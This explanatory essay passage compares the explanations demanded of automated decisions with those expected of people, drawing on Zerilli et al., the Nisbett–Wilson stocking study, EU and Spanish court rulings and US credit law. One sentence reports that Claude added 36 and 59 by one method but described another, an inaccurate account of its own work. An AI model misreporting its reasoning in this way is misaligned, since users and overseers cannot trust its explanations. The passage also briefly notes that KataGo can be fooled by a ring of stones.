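### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

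John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan asked in a 2019 paper whether such demands for explanation hold machines to a higher standard than people. People expect a bank manager to give reasons for a decision, not to describe what her neurons did, and her reasons may be wrong. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they did not mention its position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. Claude did something similar when it added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

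Zerilli and his co-authors concluded that explanations of machine decisions should give the sort of reasons people expect of one another, not a full account of the machine's inner workings. The Court of Justice asked for something similar when it preferred a concise explanation to a formula. But Article 15(1)(h) covers only automated decisions, so it would have given CK no right to an explanation if a clerk at the phone company had refused her on a hunch.

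There are good reasons for some difference. Spain's Supreme Court pointed out about BOSCO that a fault in a program can affect far more people than a clerk's mistake. People also have a fair idea of how other people go wrong, but nobody would guess from watching KataGo win that a ring of stones could fool it. And a program can often meet a standard that a person can't. A bank can rerun an application with only the address changed, but a clerk who has refused someone can't judge her again as if he had never seen her file.

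These differences justify examining programs more closely, but not excusing people from giving reasons. In the United States, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low.
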